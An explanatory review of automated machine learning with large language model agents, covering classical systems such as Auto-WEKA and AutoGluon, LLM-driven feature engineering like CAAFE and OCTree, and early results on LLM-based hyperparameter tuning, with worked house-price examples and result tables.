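# Automated machine learning with large language model agents: the state of the field in 2024

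## What AutoML did before language models, and what an agent adds

Automated machine learning (AutoML) is software that chooses and tunes a machine-learning model with little human work. A machine-learning model is a program that makes predictions. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit past examples. Someone still has to decide such things as which kind of model to train and which version of the data to use. From about 2012, researchers wrote software that made some of these decisions by systematically trying different options. In 2023 and 2024, they began to use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for the same decisions and for several that the older software had left to people.

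### From a table of houses to a tested model

*Large Language Models for Constructing and Optimizing Machine Learning Workflows* (Gu, You and colleagues, 2024) illustrates a typical task with a table of house prices. The table has 14 columns: 13 features, which describe the house and are the inputs a model predicts from, and the price. Suppose the table has 1,000 rows, one per sale, and the features include floor area, year of construction, year of sale and neighbourhood.

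The work starts with cleaning the data. Some rows lack a floor area, a few list it in square feet instead of square metres, and one neighbourhood appears under two spellings. Someone has to decide which rows to drop, which missing values to fill in, and with what.

The next step is feature engineering, which means making new columns from old ones. Subtracting the year a house was built from the year it sold gives its age at sale, which is probably more directly related to the price than either year alone.

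Someone also has to choose a model. Linear regression predicts the price as a weighted sum of the features. A decision tree sorts houses by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a random forest averages many such trees. Most of these methods also have hyperparameters, which are settings that someone chooses before training, unlike the weights that training finds. For example, a decision tree has a maximum depth. At depth 2 the tree groups very different houses together, while at depth 30 it can memorise individual sales.

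Because models can memorise, a model's score on the rows used for training is a poor guide to how well it will price the next house to come on the market. A careful practitioner therefore sets aside part of the table, say 300 rows, as test data, and uses some of the remaining 700 as validation data. The practitioner chooses between candidates by their validation scores, then computes the test score once, at the end, to estimate how well the winner will do on houses that played no part in training or choosing. This separate test is needed because some of the hundreds of candidates will do well on the validation rows by luck, so the best validation score will partly reflect luck. For house prices, Gu and colleagues suggest R², which compares the model's squared errors with those from always guessing the average price. A perfect model gets 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average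 gets 0.

### The problem that Auto-WEKA formalised

Two of these steps, choosing the model and setting its hyperparameters, became the core of AutoML. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, argued that software should take them together, and named the task combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH. They defined it as computing

$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\ \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\ \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\ \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big).$$

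Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available learning algorithms and $A^{(j)}$ is one of them, such as the random forest. Each algorithm has its own set $\Lambda^{(j)}$ of permitted hyperparameter settings; $\lambda$ is one such setting, and $A^{(j)}_{\lambda}$ is the algorithm run with it. The software splits the training data into $k$ equal parts, called folds. In round $i$ it trains on every fold except the $i$-th ($\mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$) and measures the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that grows as predictions get worse, on the fold it left out ($\mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$). It then averages the $k$ losses to get the average validation loss. The argmin is the set of algorithm and setting pairs that make this average smallest, and $A^*_{\lambda^*}$ is one such pair. The formula uses $\in$ instead of $=$ because several pairs may tie.

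In the 2012 paper, the loss was the share of misclassified cases. House prices are a continuous outcome. *Auto-WEKA* (Kotthoff, Thornton and colleagues, 2019), a book chapter on the same system, extended the definition to such outcomes without changing the formula.

An invented example shows why the algorithm and its settings should be chosen together. The loss is the average error in thousands of dollars, measured on each of three folds. Linear regression has losses of 36, 33 and 36, an average of 35. A random forest averages 37 at its default settings, but with a maximum depth of 5 its losses are 31, 35 and 30, an average of 32. Someone who compares algorithms at their defaults and then tunes only the winner will keep the regression and miss the better forest, which a joint search over algorithms and settings finds.

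There are too many pairs of algorithm and hyperparameter settings to try them all. Auto-WEKA searched WEKA, an open-source package that offered 39 classification algorithms as well as methods for discarding useless features. Together these had 786 hyperparameters. Even if each is limited to at most ten values, there are more than $10^{47}$ possible settings. Many hyperparameters also matter only under certain conditions. Tree depth, for example, is irrelevant to linear regression. Thornton and colleagues dealt with this by treating the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter, at the root of a tree of settings, so that a single optimiser could search everything.

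That optimiser used Bayesian optimisation. It fits a second, fast statistical model to the results so far, which predicts the loss of an untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. If $c_{min}$ is the lowest loss found so far and $c$ is the loss a new setting might have, the improvement is $\max\{c_{min} - c,\ 0\}$. The optimiser picks the setting with the largest improvement, averaged over the uncertainty in $c$. This average can be large because the predicted loss is low or because nobody has tried a similar setting, which leaves the prediction uncertain. The software then trains with the chosen setting, adds the result to its record, refits the second model and repeats until time runs out.

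With 120 processor-hours per dataset, the better version of Auto-WEKA reached a lower validation error on 20 of 21 datasets than a random search with more than three times the computing budget. Its lead was smaller on test data, where it beat the simpler methods on 15 datasets, tied on three and lost on three. On the German Credit dataset, which has only 700 training rows, Auto-WEKA's choice had the lowest validation error of the four methods compared (19.6%) but the highest test error (28.3%). Auto-WEKA did best on all of the 11 largest datasets, which Thornton and colleagues attribute to the fact that more data lowers the risk of overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in the data.

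### Its successors, and what they needed from people

Several widely used systems followed. Auto-sklearn brought the approach to scikit-learn, a Python library. It also used results from earlier datasets to give the search a good start, and combined many of the models it trained into an ensemble. TPOT searched for whole sequences of processing steps and models with a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidates and keeps the better ones.

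Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020) argued in *AutoGluon-Tabular* that CASH systems spend much of their computing time on settings that no reasonable data scientist would consider. AutoGluon instead trains a short, fixed list of model types and stacks them in layers, so that each layer receives the predictions of the one below along with the original features. In two popular competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, it beat 99% of the participants after four hours of training on the raw data. Software without a language model could therefore already outperform most human competitors on some tables in 2020, and later systems should be measured against that standard.

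All these systems still needed someone to define the search space, which is the set of candidate models, settings or programs that the method may try. Auto-WEKA used hand-set ranges and sampling densities for every hyperparameter. *AutoML in the Age of Large Language Models* (Tornede, Deng and colleagues, 2023), a survey written largely by AutoML researchers, calls this step crucial and hard even for an expert, because a narrow range makes the search fast but may leave out the best value. Users also had to choose a measure to optimise and decide how long to search, and they usually had to clean the data. Erickson and colleagues complained that many frameworks of the time accepted only numeric data with no missing values, and that others made the user declare the type of each column. AutoGluon automated much of this work. It inspects the values in each column to classify it as numbers, categories,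 dates or text, and discards columns that fit none of these.

Classical systems inspected the values in a table but did not use the meaning of its column names. If "year of construction" in the house-price table is renamed "x7", a classical system returns the same model, because nothing in the CASH formula depends on what a column is called. These systems also could not use what people have written about houses or machine learning. As partial exceptions, some systems learned from numerical records of earlier runs, and some optimisers accepted an expert's guess about where good settings lie. In both cases the knowledge had to be numerical, so a person had to translate a textbook, a data dictionary or a competition winner's forum post before a system could use it.

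### Agents and scaffolds

A language model can use such text directly. But on its own it only produces more text, and a setting it recommends remains a guess until somebody trains a model with it. An LLM agent can test the guess itself. It is a large language model that acts in a loop, for example by running code, and receives the result of each action before taking the next. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the language model, which prompts it, runs its programs and determines what happens next.

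For the house-price table, a scaffold might send the model the task description, the column names and a few sample rows, and ask for a complete Python program. Say the first program crashes because the neighbourhoods are words and the chosen regression takes only numbers. The scaffold passes the error message back, and the model writes a corrected version, which runs and prints a validation R² of 0.81. The scaffold saves the program with its score and asks for something better. When the time limit arrives it keeps whichever program scored highest on validation data. (Keeping the highest scorer also means that the German Credit problem carries over to agents unchanged.)

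Scaffolds differ a good deal in how much they leave to the language model. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) describes some that follow a fixed sequence from cleaning to evaluation, and others that revise the plan as results come in. It lists four usual parts of an agent: a profile that sets its role, a memory of earlier steps, a planning part, and an action part that runs code or calls other tools.

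By this definition, some early systems with "AutoML" in their names were hardly agents. AutoML-GPT, from 2023, asked a language model to predict the training log that a given setting would produce, then tuned the setting based on that prediction. Tornede and colleagues point out that it never evaluated a real pipeline. It was fast and used little compute, but it had no way to detect errors in the predicted log.

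### Component, author, assistant

Language models have taken three roles in this work, and they call for different tests.

In its most limited role, the language model is one component of a classical optimiser. Conventional code runs the search and measures the results, while the language model does a single task, such as proposing the next setting, predicting how a setting will perform, or writing code for new features, as in a system called CAAFE. The fair comparison is with the same optimiser using another method for that task.

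A language model can also write the whole training program, as in AIDE, a 2024 agent that searches over complete programs. The search space is then anything that can be written in code. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) calls classical AutoML rigid compared with agents that can, in principle, implement any algorithm. This flexibility is of little use if an agent keeps writing the same few programs.

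Finally, as a research assistant, the language model helps discover something new about machine learning by suggesting hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting the results. A single score is no longer enough to judge how well it did. *AgentX* (2026), which similarly divides the field into pipeline builders, engineering agents and research agents, notes that research agents must also reason about novelty, the validity of evidence and reproducibility.

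Recent evidence is mixed on whether improved language models have made agents more effective as authors of a whole program than as components of a classical search. *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning* (Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two roles on four datasets, with 50 trials for each method. In the first role, an agent edited the whole program of a small neural network and kept each change that raised the validation score. It finished 0.1% behind classical tuning and cost $20 to $50 per dataset. In the second, an agent wrote alternative code for each part of the network, without access to the data, and a classical optimiser chose among the pieces. This method finished 1.3% ahead and cost $10 in total. Over 45 datasets and several kinds of model, the average gain was 0.6%, rising to 2.0% on small and medium tables with a numerical target, such as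 house prices. One model gained almost nothing because its developers had already tuned its search space with great care.

*Agentic Search Spaces* dealt with tidy tables. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (2026) tested agents on records from machines and batteries, where much of the work is turning raw measurements into features. The best agents cut the baseline's error by between a third and nearly half, while AutoML cut it by less than a fifth, even with a set of generic features to work from. Part of that gap arises because AutoML was counted as zero on one dataset where nobody ran it. But the strongest agent also led AutoML by 24 points on five little-known datasets, about the same as on famous ones, so its lead is unlikely to come from recalling published solutions. Four datasets and one benchmark are too little evidence for a firm conclusion, but the two papers' results are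 consistent with agents adding most where the features do not yet exist.

### A map of the field in 2024

The survey by Gu and colleagues is a good record of where researchers had got to by late 2024. It divides a project into the stages of the house-price example and marks, for 22 systems, the stages in which a language model does some of the work. Counting the marks gives this picture:

| Stage | Typical use of the language model | Systems (of 22) |
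|---|---|---|
| Data preprocessing | Finding datasets, filling gaps, suggesting transformations | 8 |
| Feature engineering | Selecting columns or writing new ones | 6 |
| Model selection | Picking a model from a catalogue or generating one | 13 |
| Hyperparameter optimisation | Proposing settings, with or without real training runs | 9 |
| Workflow evaluation | Predicting performance in place of a full training run | 4 |

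No system covers all five stages, and 12 of the 22 cover only one. Most effort went into choosing models, which classical AutoML already did well. Fewer than half as many systems cover feature engineering, where the meaning of a column name should help most. Few systems cover evaluation, but this gap matters less because training a model and measuring its error doesn't require a language model and is more reliable than using one.

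The marks show only that a language model took part in a stage, not whether it helped. The survey's categories also fit some systems badly. AgentHPO, a tuning system, is listed among those that predict performance without training, although one of its two agents trains the models, according to the description beside it. Agents that work on the whole program at once, such as AIDE, are missing from the table. Gu and colleagues mention them under future directions, and complain that these agents make it hard for a user to change one stage without affecting the rest.

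A year later, Rahman and colleagues mapped 45 systems onto six stages, from understanding the business problem to deploying and monitoring the finished model. The 2024 table includes neither of those two stages. Most of the 45 systems concentrated on exploring data and building models, and neglected the first and last stages. For the house-price table, people would still have to decide whether sale price is the right thing to predict, and notice when a model trained on old sales no longer fits the market.

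## Making features with a language model

A classical system makes new columns by trying operations from a fixed list. Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, argued that a language model could do better because it can use what the columns mean. They illustrate this with a plot of labelled points, where the label of a new point is hard to guess without context. A reader who knows what the data describe can derive a column for weekday or weekend, which makes the pattern clear.

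Suppose, for example, that a shop numbers its trading days from 1, and the busy days are 6, 7, 13, 14, 20 and 21. A decision tree splits a column at thresholds, so it needs new cuts for every weekend, and those cuts don't help it predict day 27. Someone who knows that day 1 was a Monday can compute a weekend column, which the tree needs to cut only once. A classical search finds that column only if its list of operations includes the remainder after division by 7.

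Meaning also narrows the search. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LATTEArena*, write automated feature engineering as two nested problems:

$$\min_{\phi \in \Phi} \ \mathcal{L}\big(\theta^*(\phi),\ \mathcal{D}_{\text{valid},\phi}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\phi) \in \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(\theta,\ \mathcal{D}_{\text{train},\phi}\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is a recipe for changing the columns, such as subtracting the year of construction from the year of sale, and $\Phi$ is the set of permitted recipes. Applying the recipe to the training and validation data gives $\mathcal{D}_{\text{train},\phi}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{valid},\phi}$. The inner problem is to train the model's weights $\theta$ on the changed training data, and the outer problem is to find the recipe with the lowest validation loss.

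The trouble is that $\Phi$ is very large. If all 13 features in the house-price table were numbers, adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing pairs of them would give 468 new columns. Repeating this on the enlarged table would give almost 700,000 more. A person who knows about houses would try perhaps a dozen of these, whereas testing them all would turn up many that look useful on the validation data only by chance.

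### How CAAFE works

Hollmann and colleagues built this idea into CAAFE (Context-Aware Automated Feature Engineering). The user supplies a table and a written description of it. The scaffold puts this description into a prompt with each column's name, data type and percentage of missing values, plus ten random rows. The language model's task is to write Python code that adds one useful column. The code may also drop columns that have become redundant. Before the code, the model must name the new feature, explain why it should help, and list sample values of the columns used to make it.

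The scaffold then runs the code and tests the result with TabPFN, a neural network for small tables that Hollmann, Müller and others released in 2022. Its developers trained it on a very large number of artificial tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table, it predicts the unlabelled ones without further training, which makes it fast enough to use repeatedly in a loop.

CAAFE measures two things. Accuracy is the share of cases that the classifier gets right. ROC AUC is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The scaffold computes both with and without the new column on ten random validation splits and averages the changes, $\overline{\Delta \text{ACC}}$ and $\overline{\Delta \text{AUC}}$. It keeps the column if

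$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\overline{\Delta \text{ACC}} + \overline{\Delta \text{AUC}}\big) > 0$$

and otherwise restores the table as it was. The language model sees the outcome and proposes another column, for ten rounds in all.

In one CAAFE run, the table held final tic-tac-toe positions, and the task was to predict whether x had won. In the second round, GPT-4 added a column counting the lines o had completed. Accuracy rose from 0.980 to 1.000 and ROC AUC from 0.987 to 1.000. The two gains averaged 0.0165, so CAAFE kept the column.

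If the code crashes, the scaffold passes the error message to the language model for the next round. The code crashed for 52 of the 700 features in the main experiment, and CAAFE recovered every time. On a health-insurance table, for example, the first version of the code didn't handle missing values, but the next one did. A full run took under five minutes per dataset, nine-tenths of it spent waiting for GPT-4 to write code.

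CAAFE keeps a column if its average gain over the ten splits is above zero, so a useless column can stay in by chance. Hollmann and colleagues acknowledge that they used no statistical test. They also warn that the explanations can sound sensible without being true. In one demonstration, they invented a dataset of names to be classified as doctors or nurses and showed GPT-4 a sample in which all the doctors had men's names. GPT-4 proposed a column for whether the name ends in "a", and its explanation mentioned a possible gender bias in the two professions. CAAFE would keep such a column whenever the data had the same bias.

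### Where CAAFE's gain came from

The main test used 14 small classification datasets of at most 2,000 rows each. Ten came from OpenML, a public repository, and were old enough for GPT-4 to have seen them in training. The other four came from Kaggle and were newer than its training data. Hollmann and colleagues split each dataset in half for training and testing, and repeated this five times. With TabPFN as the final model, GPT-4's features raised the mean ROC AUC from 0.798 to 0.822, and scores rose on 11 of the 14 datasets. The researchers compare this gain to that from replacing logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, with a random forest.

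The scores for single datasets give a different impression. The table below groups them and adds up the gains.

| Datasets | ROC AUC before | With GPT-4's features | Mean gain | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.6989 | 0.9536 | 0.2547 | 77% |
| Balance-scale | 0.8444 | 0.8820 | 0.0376 | 11% |
| Eight others from OpenML | 0.8414 | 0.8441 | 0.0027 | 7% |
| Four newer ones from Kaggle | 0.7246 | 0.7284 | 0.0038 | 5% |

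The 14 gains sum to 0.329, and 0.255 of that comes from tic-tac-toe. The mean gain over the other 13 datasets is 0.0057, about a quarter of the mean over all 14. Balance-scale accounts for half of the total gain on those 13.

The descriptions of tic-tac-toe and balance-scale that GPT-4 received both included the labelling rule, so GPT-4 only needed to turn it into code. In tic-tac-toe, the answer is yes when x has three in a row. In balance-scale, which asks which way a scale will tip, the rule is to multiply each weight by its distance and compare the two products. TabPFN solved the full tic-tac-toe dataset perfectly, so the experimenters cut it to 95 rows, too few for TabPFN to work out the rule from examples.

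The experiment shows that GPT-4 could read a rule in English and write it as a column, which none of the classical methods could do. GPT-3.5 could not do it in this experiment either, and its tic-tac-toe score did not change. The ability is useful when a written rule explains part of an outcome, as a tariff or an eligibility criterion might. Someone who has the complete rule can compute the answer without machine learning. The experiment is much weaker evidence that general knowledge about patients, borrowers or flights improves predictions. The best example of such an improvement is a dataset on sore throats in children, where the gain was 0.010 and one of CAAFE's features marks patients who have both a fever and a runny nose.

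When Hollmann and colleagues hid the description and column names from GPT-4, the mean fell from 0.822 to 0.800. Most of this drop probably comes from losing the gain on tic-tac-toe, so it does not prove that the words matter across all the datasets. At a mean of 0.800, the gains on all 14 datasets total only about 0.03, far less than tic-tac-toe alone had contributed.

The four Kaggle datasets are the fairest test, since GPT-4 can't have memorised them. CAAFE improved results on all four, but on three of them at least one of two classical tools, AutoFeat and Deep Feature Synthesis, did better. These tools combine columns without regard to their meaning. On Spaceship Titanic, a made-up passenger list, AutoFeat reached 0.849 and CAAFE 0.841, and using both gave 0.853. Over all 14 datasets, neither classical tool improved TabPFN on average.

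### Rules and decision trees instead of free code

Two systems from 2024, FeatLLM and OCTree, changed what the language model writes and what it gets back.

FeatLLM, by Han and colleagues, is meant for tables with a handful of labelled rows. The language model reads those rows and writes conditions typical of each class. For expensive houses, it might write "floor area above 150 square metres" and "built after 2000". The scaffold turns each condition into a yes-or-no column, and a simple model learns a weight for each column. The scaffold repeats the procedure several times from the start and combines the predictions of the resulting models, whereas CAAFE improves a single table round by round. FeatLLM's yes-or-no columns are easy to check, but they cannot express a continuous quantity such as price per square metre.

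OCTree, by Nam and colleagues, keeps the round-by-round loop but returns richer feedback. After each proposal, the scaffold fits a small decision tree to the data and writes it out as text. The language model then receives its best earlier rules with their scores and trees. A score of 0.84 shows only how well a feature did, while a tree that splits first on neighbourhood and then on floor area, at 120 square metres, also shows which columns help predict the target and where the thresholds lie. When Hao and colleagues replaced the tree with ordinary statistics about the columns, the system used nearly four times as many tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge) and did slightly worse on validation data.

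Neither design performs much better than CAAFE. *MedFeat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared all three on seven hospital and health-survey tasks, such as predicting death in intensive care. The final model was XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its mean ROC AUC was 0.694 both on the original columns and with CAAFE, and 0.698 with OCTree. FeatLLM scored 0.500 on five of the seven tasks, no better than guessing, though it was designed for data very different from these large tables with rare outcomes.

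Zhang and colleagues' system, MedFeat, did better, with a mean of 0.713. Its prompts to the language model include the type of the current model and the columns that model relies on. For logistic regression, the prompts request products and other non-linear combinations, which a linear model can't form on its own. Logistic regression on the original columns still averaged 0.719, higher than XGBoost with MedFeat's features. On these tasks, switching from XGBoost to logistic regression improved the mean more than any of the feature generators did, and adding MedFeat's features then raised logistic regression to 0.735.

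### Which operations language models choose

A language model that understands a table should pick suitable operations for it. Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, tested this by giving four models a list of 21 operations. Ten were simple, such as adding or dividing two columns. The other 11 were more complex, such as grouping rows by one column and summarising another within each group. For the house-price table, a grouped feature might be the average floor area in each neighbourhood, or the rank of a house's floor area within its neighbourhood.

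Nobody knows the best operations for a given dataset, so Küken and colleagues used those chosen by OpenFE as a stand-in. OpenFE is a classical tool that generates every feature its operations allow, then prunes the list in stages by how much each feature helps a model. They used 27 classification datasets from a standard AutoML benchmark, after removing eight that at least one of the language models seemed to have memorised. Each language model produced 27,000 features in total across five repetitions, with the operations listed in a different order each time. The scaffold added a feature to the table only if it raised the validation score.

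The two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, strongly preferred simple arithmetic. GPT-4o-mini chose multiplication 32% of the time, and five operations, including addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, made up 94% of its choices. It almost never took an average within groups. OpenFE spread its choices over twice as many operations, and its most common choice, at 13%, was ranking within groups. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, came closer to OpenFE and most often chose averages within groups. When Küken and colleagues replaced the names of the operations with numbers, the preference for simple ones disappeared, so it came from the names, not their position in the prompt. The larger GPT-4o, which they tried on four datasets, had much the same preference as GPT-4o-mini.

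They then measured how the features affected LightGBM, a model in the same family as XGBoost. The last column below excludes the shuttle dataset and is calculated from their rounded scores.

| Source of features | Datasets improved (of 27) | Mean change in ROC AUC | Mean change without shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFE | 21 | +0.64% | +0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | +0.17% | −0.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | +0.16% | 0.0% |
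| GPT-4o-mini | 10 | −0.51% | −0.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6 | −1.16% | −1.3% |

As with CAAFE, one dataset, shuttle, has a large effect on the averages. Without it, the gains of the two small models disappear and OpenFE's gain falls by half. OpenFE still leads, because it also improved results on most of the other datasets.

Küken and colleagues conclude that the bias towards simple operations harms accuracy, but their evidence is suggestive at best. Although the two most biased models did worst, the four models compared differ in many other ways. When the researchers examined the datasets with the largest changes, no type of operation stood out. Overfitting is at least as good an explanation, since every harmful feature had first raised a validation score.

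The language models also had less to work with than they do in CAAFE. They could not write code, so they could not express a rule like three in a row. Some tables also had uninformative column names. Küken and colleagues' example prompt, for a dataset on blood donors, has columns called V1 to V4, whereas Hollmann and colleagues deliberately avoided OpenML datasets with numbered columns. The study is therefore a good test of whether language models can replace a classical search, but it doesn't reliably measure how much they gain from knowing what the data mean.

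### Larger comparisons in 2026

In 2026, Hao and colleagues classified 15 of these systems by their components. They rebuilt the main designs as 24 configurations of shared components, so that methods would not differ in hidden details such as how they discard weak features. They left out datasets that earlier systems had nearly solved, including balance-scale. Most runs used GPT-4o. The search scored each candidate feature with a random forest on validation data. Hao and colleagues then measured the gain on test data twice, once with the same random forest and once with AutoGluon, the classical system that trains and stacks many models.

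On nine classification datasets, the configurations with a language model raised validation accuracy by 2.0 to 3.6 percentage points. The gains were smaller on test data, where accuracy changed by −0.06 to +0.86 points with the random forest and by −0.73 to +0.13 with AutoGluon. With AutoGluon, 14 of the 22 configurations in the main comparison made the predictions worse. AutoFeat, the classical tool that Hollmann and colleagues had also used, gained only 0.31 points on validation data, but on test data it gained 0.72 with the random forest and 0.31 with AutoGluon, the latter more than any configuration with a language model. A second classical method, based on reinforcement learning, overfitted in the same way as the language models and ended at −0.07.

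On the four datasets with numerical targets, however, AutoFeat failed to improve even the validation score. The best language-model configuration reduced AutoGluon's error by only 0.0001, on errors of roughly 0.03 to 0.10. Language models had a clearer advantage in speed, since most configurations took about a tenth of the time of the two classical methods.

Hao and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Removing the column descriptions but keeping the column names cut the validation gain by 6%, while removing the conventional filter that discards weak features cut it by 40%. One of the strongest configurations refines each feature over many calls to the language model, but simple prompting did better than it on validation data when both were given the same number of tokens.

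Better language models seem to write better features. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) tested CAAFE and OCTree with several generations of language model on 13 classification datasets. With XGBoost as the final model, OpenFE's mean ROC AUC was 0.856. CAAFE scored 0.852 with GPT-3.5, 0.859 with GPT-4o and 0.871 with GPT-5. OCTree scored 0.860 with GPT-3.5 and 0.877 with GPT-5. With GPT-4o, both systems also beat OpenFE by about 0.01 on one of the datasets that contained private company data no language model could have seen.

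This is the best recent result for language models against classical search, but it probably overstates their lead. Li and colleagues describe splitting each dataset into training and validation parts. If the reported scores come from the same validation rows used to choose features, they include the kind of chance gains that Hao and colleagues saw disappear on test data. Li and colleagues' own system uses Bayesian optimisation, a classical AutoML method, to choose which of the language model's 15 proposals to test in each round. With GPT-5, it scored 0.880, slightly more than OCTree.

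Results with a still newer model repeat the pattern in CAAFE's data. *LLM Genetic Feature Engineering* (Thompson, Ştefănescu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to write features for XGBoost, and a genetic algorithm to recombine the better ones. On 19 classification datasets, test accuracy rose by an average of 2.5% relative to the original columns. It rose by 24% on balance-scale, to a perfect score, and by 15% on a dataset of endgames from the board game jungle chess, where the rules of the game also determine the right answer. The mean gain on the other 17 was about 0.5%. Tic-tac-toe, this time with all 958 rows, had no room for improvement because XGBoost already classified every test position correctly.

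Small datasets lowered that average the most. On a survey of contraceptive use with 1,473 rows, the chosen features raised validation accuracy by 15% but lowered test accuracy by 7%. On a dataset of 736 eucalyptus plantings, validation accuracy rose by 20% and test accuracy fell by 7%. On datasets of more than 40,000 rows, the changes in validation and test accuracy agreed to within about 0.2 points. A model most needs outside knowledge when a dataset is small, because it has few examples to learn from, but validation scores are also least reliable then for distinguishing useful features from ones that scored well by chance.

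### What strong models leave to gain

A new column helps only if the final model could not have found the same pattern by itself. TabPFN and AutoGluon find many patterns themselves, so features that help a random forest often do nothing for them. For the 2022 version of TabPFN, CAAFE's results suggest a gain of a few thousandths of ROC AUC on ordinary tables, and more where a written rule defines the answer. That figure may not hold for later versions, since a much improved TabPFN appeared in *Nature* in 2025. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026) reports TabPFN's scores with features from AutoFeat, OpenFE, OCTree and two other systems that use language models. On each of four tasks, the scores were within 1.4 points of one another, mostly less than the variation between repeated runs. If language models have an advantage over classical search here, it is too small to show up in tests of this size.

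Classical search is the better choice when column names are uninformative, or when the useful features are statistics within groups, which the commercial models in Küken and colleagues' study underused. However, it needs a suitable final model. In Zhang and colleagues' medical tests, OpenFE left XGBoost's average score unchanged but made logistic regression much worse. For example, logistic regression's ROC AUC for predicting deaths on hospital wards fell from 0.839 to 0.491.

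The case for using a language model is strongest when a table contains information that arithmetic can't extract. A house listing may say that the kitchen is new or that the roof leaks, and none of OpenFE's operations can turn that into a feature. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) used a language model to turn text into categories in data from Kickstarter, Amazon Books and Stack Overflow. It compared these categories with two standard ways of turning text into numbers, one based on word counts and the other on a neural network's summary of each sentence. On all three datasets, a model that used all three kinds of feature predicted better than one that used only one or two of them.

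## Tuning hyperparameters with a language model

A random forest has the same hyperparameters whatever the data, and manuals, textbooks and competition write-ups are full of advice about them. Language models have trained on much of this advice. From 2023, several groups tested whether a language model could find good settings in fewer trials than classical search. Each trial involves training a model with one set of hyperparameter values and measuring its validation score. When a training run takes hours, needing 10 trials instead of 50 saves a good deal of money.

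### Random search and Bayesian optimisation

Random search draws every setting independently from the permitted ranges, without using the results of earlier draws. If 5% of the search space is good, ten draws have a 40% chance of including a good setting ($1 - 0.95^{10}$), and 100 draws have a 99% chance.

Bayesian optimisation, which Auto-WEKA used, does learn from earlier trials. Researchers call its fast model of past results the surrogate. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which predicts the loss of an untried setting mainly from the results at similar settings, and becomes less certain the further away those are. An acquisition rule then uses the predictions to pick the next trial. Auto-WEKA's rule, the average improvement on the lowest loss so far, $c_{min}$, goes by the name of expected improvement (EI) and is one of the most popular. If the surrogate's prediction for a setting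 is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it works out as

$$\text{EI} = (c_{min} - \mu)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{c_{min} - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the area under it to the left of $z$.

In the random forest example for house prices, the best loss so far is 32, at a maximum depth of 5. Suppose the surrogate predicts a loss of 31.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 for depth 6, which is close to what has already worked. The expected improvement is 0.54. For depth 20, which is untested, it predicts a loss of 34 with a standard deviation of 4. The predicted loss is worse, but the expected improvement is higher, at 0.79, because there is a fair chance of a loss well below 32. The optimiser therefore tries depth 20. If the loss turns out to be 37, the refitted surrogate will predict high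 losses for deep trees with much less uncertainty, and the optimiser will probably try depth 6 next.

SMAC, the optimiser behind the better version of Auto-WEKA, uses a random forest as its surrogate and takes the disagreement among the trees as the uncertainty. The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) instead divides past trials into good and bad, estimates where each group lies in the search space, and picks settings that are much more typical of the good group.

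Classical methods that predict good hyperparameters from earlier trials need some results first, so they usually start with random or evenly spaced trials. Zhang, Desai and colleagues (2023) argue in *Using Large Language Models for Hyperparameter Optimization* that classical methods typically struggle for the first $2^d$ trials when there are $d$ hyperparameters. With five hyperparameters, that is 32 trials, which is more than many people can run.

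### Proposing settings from the history of trials

Zhang and colleagues tried the simplest way to use a language model, with no surrogate model or acquisition rule. The prompt describes the type of model to be tuned, its hyperparameters and their ranges, and the language model outputs one setting. The scaffold trains the model with that setting, returns the validation error to the language model and requests another setting, until the budget runs out.

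They tested this on 32 tasks from HPOBench, a standard benchmark, pairing eight datasets with four kinds of model that have two to five hyperparameters each. They compared it with random search and two versions of Bayesian optimisation from the SMAC library, giving every method the same number of trials. With ten trials, GPT-4 Turbo beat random search on 81% of the tasks, while the two Bayesian optimisers did so on 56% and 50%. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost to random search on more than half of the tasks.

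The table gives the median reduction in validation error relative to random search with the same budget. The last two rows leave out neural networks because training them so often would have taken too much compute.

| Trials | Tasks | GPT-4 Turbo | Bayesian, random forest | Bayesian, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 15.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 30 | 32 | 18.9% | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| 60 | 24 | 16.3% | 19.6% | 14.4% |
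| 100 | 24 | 11.7% | 14.2% | 12.8% |

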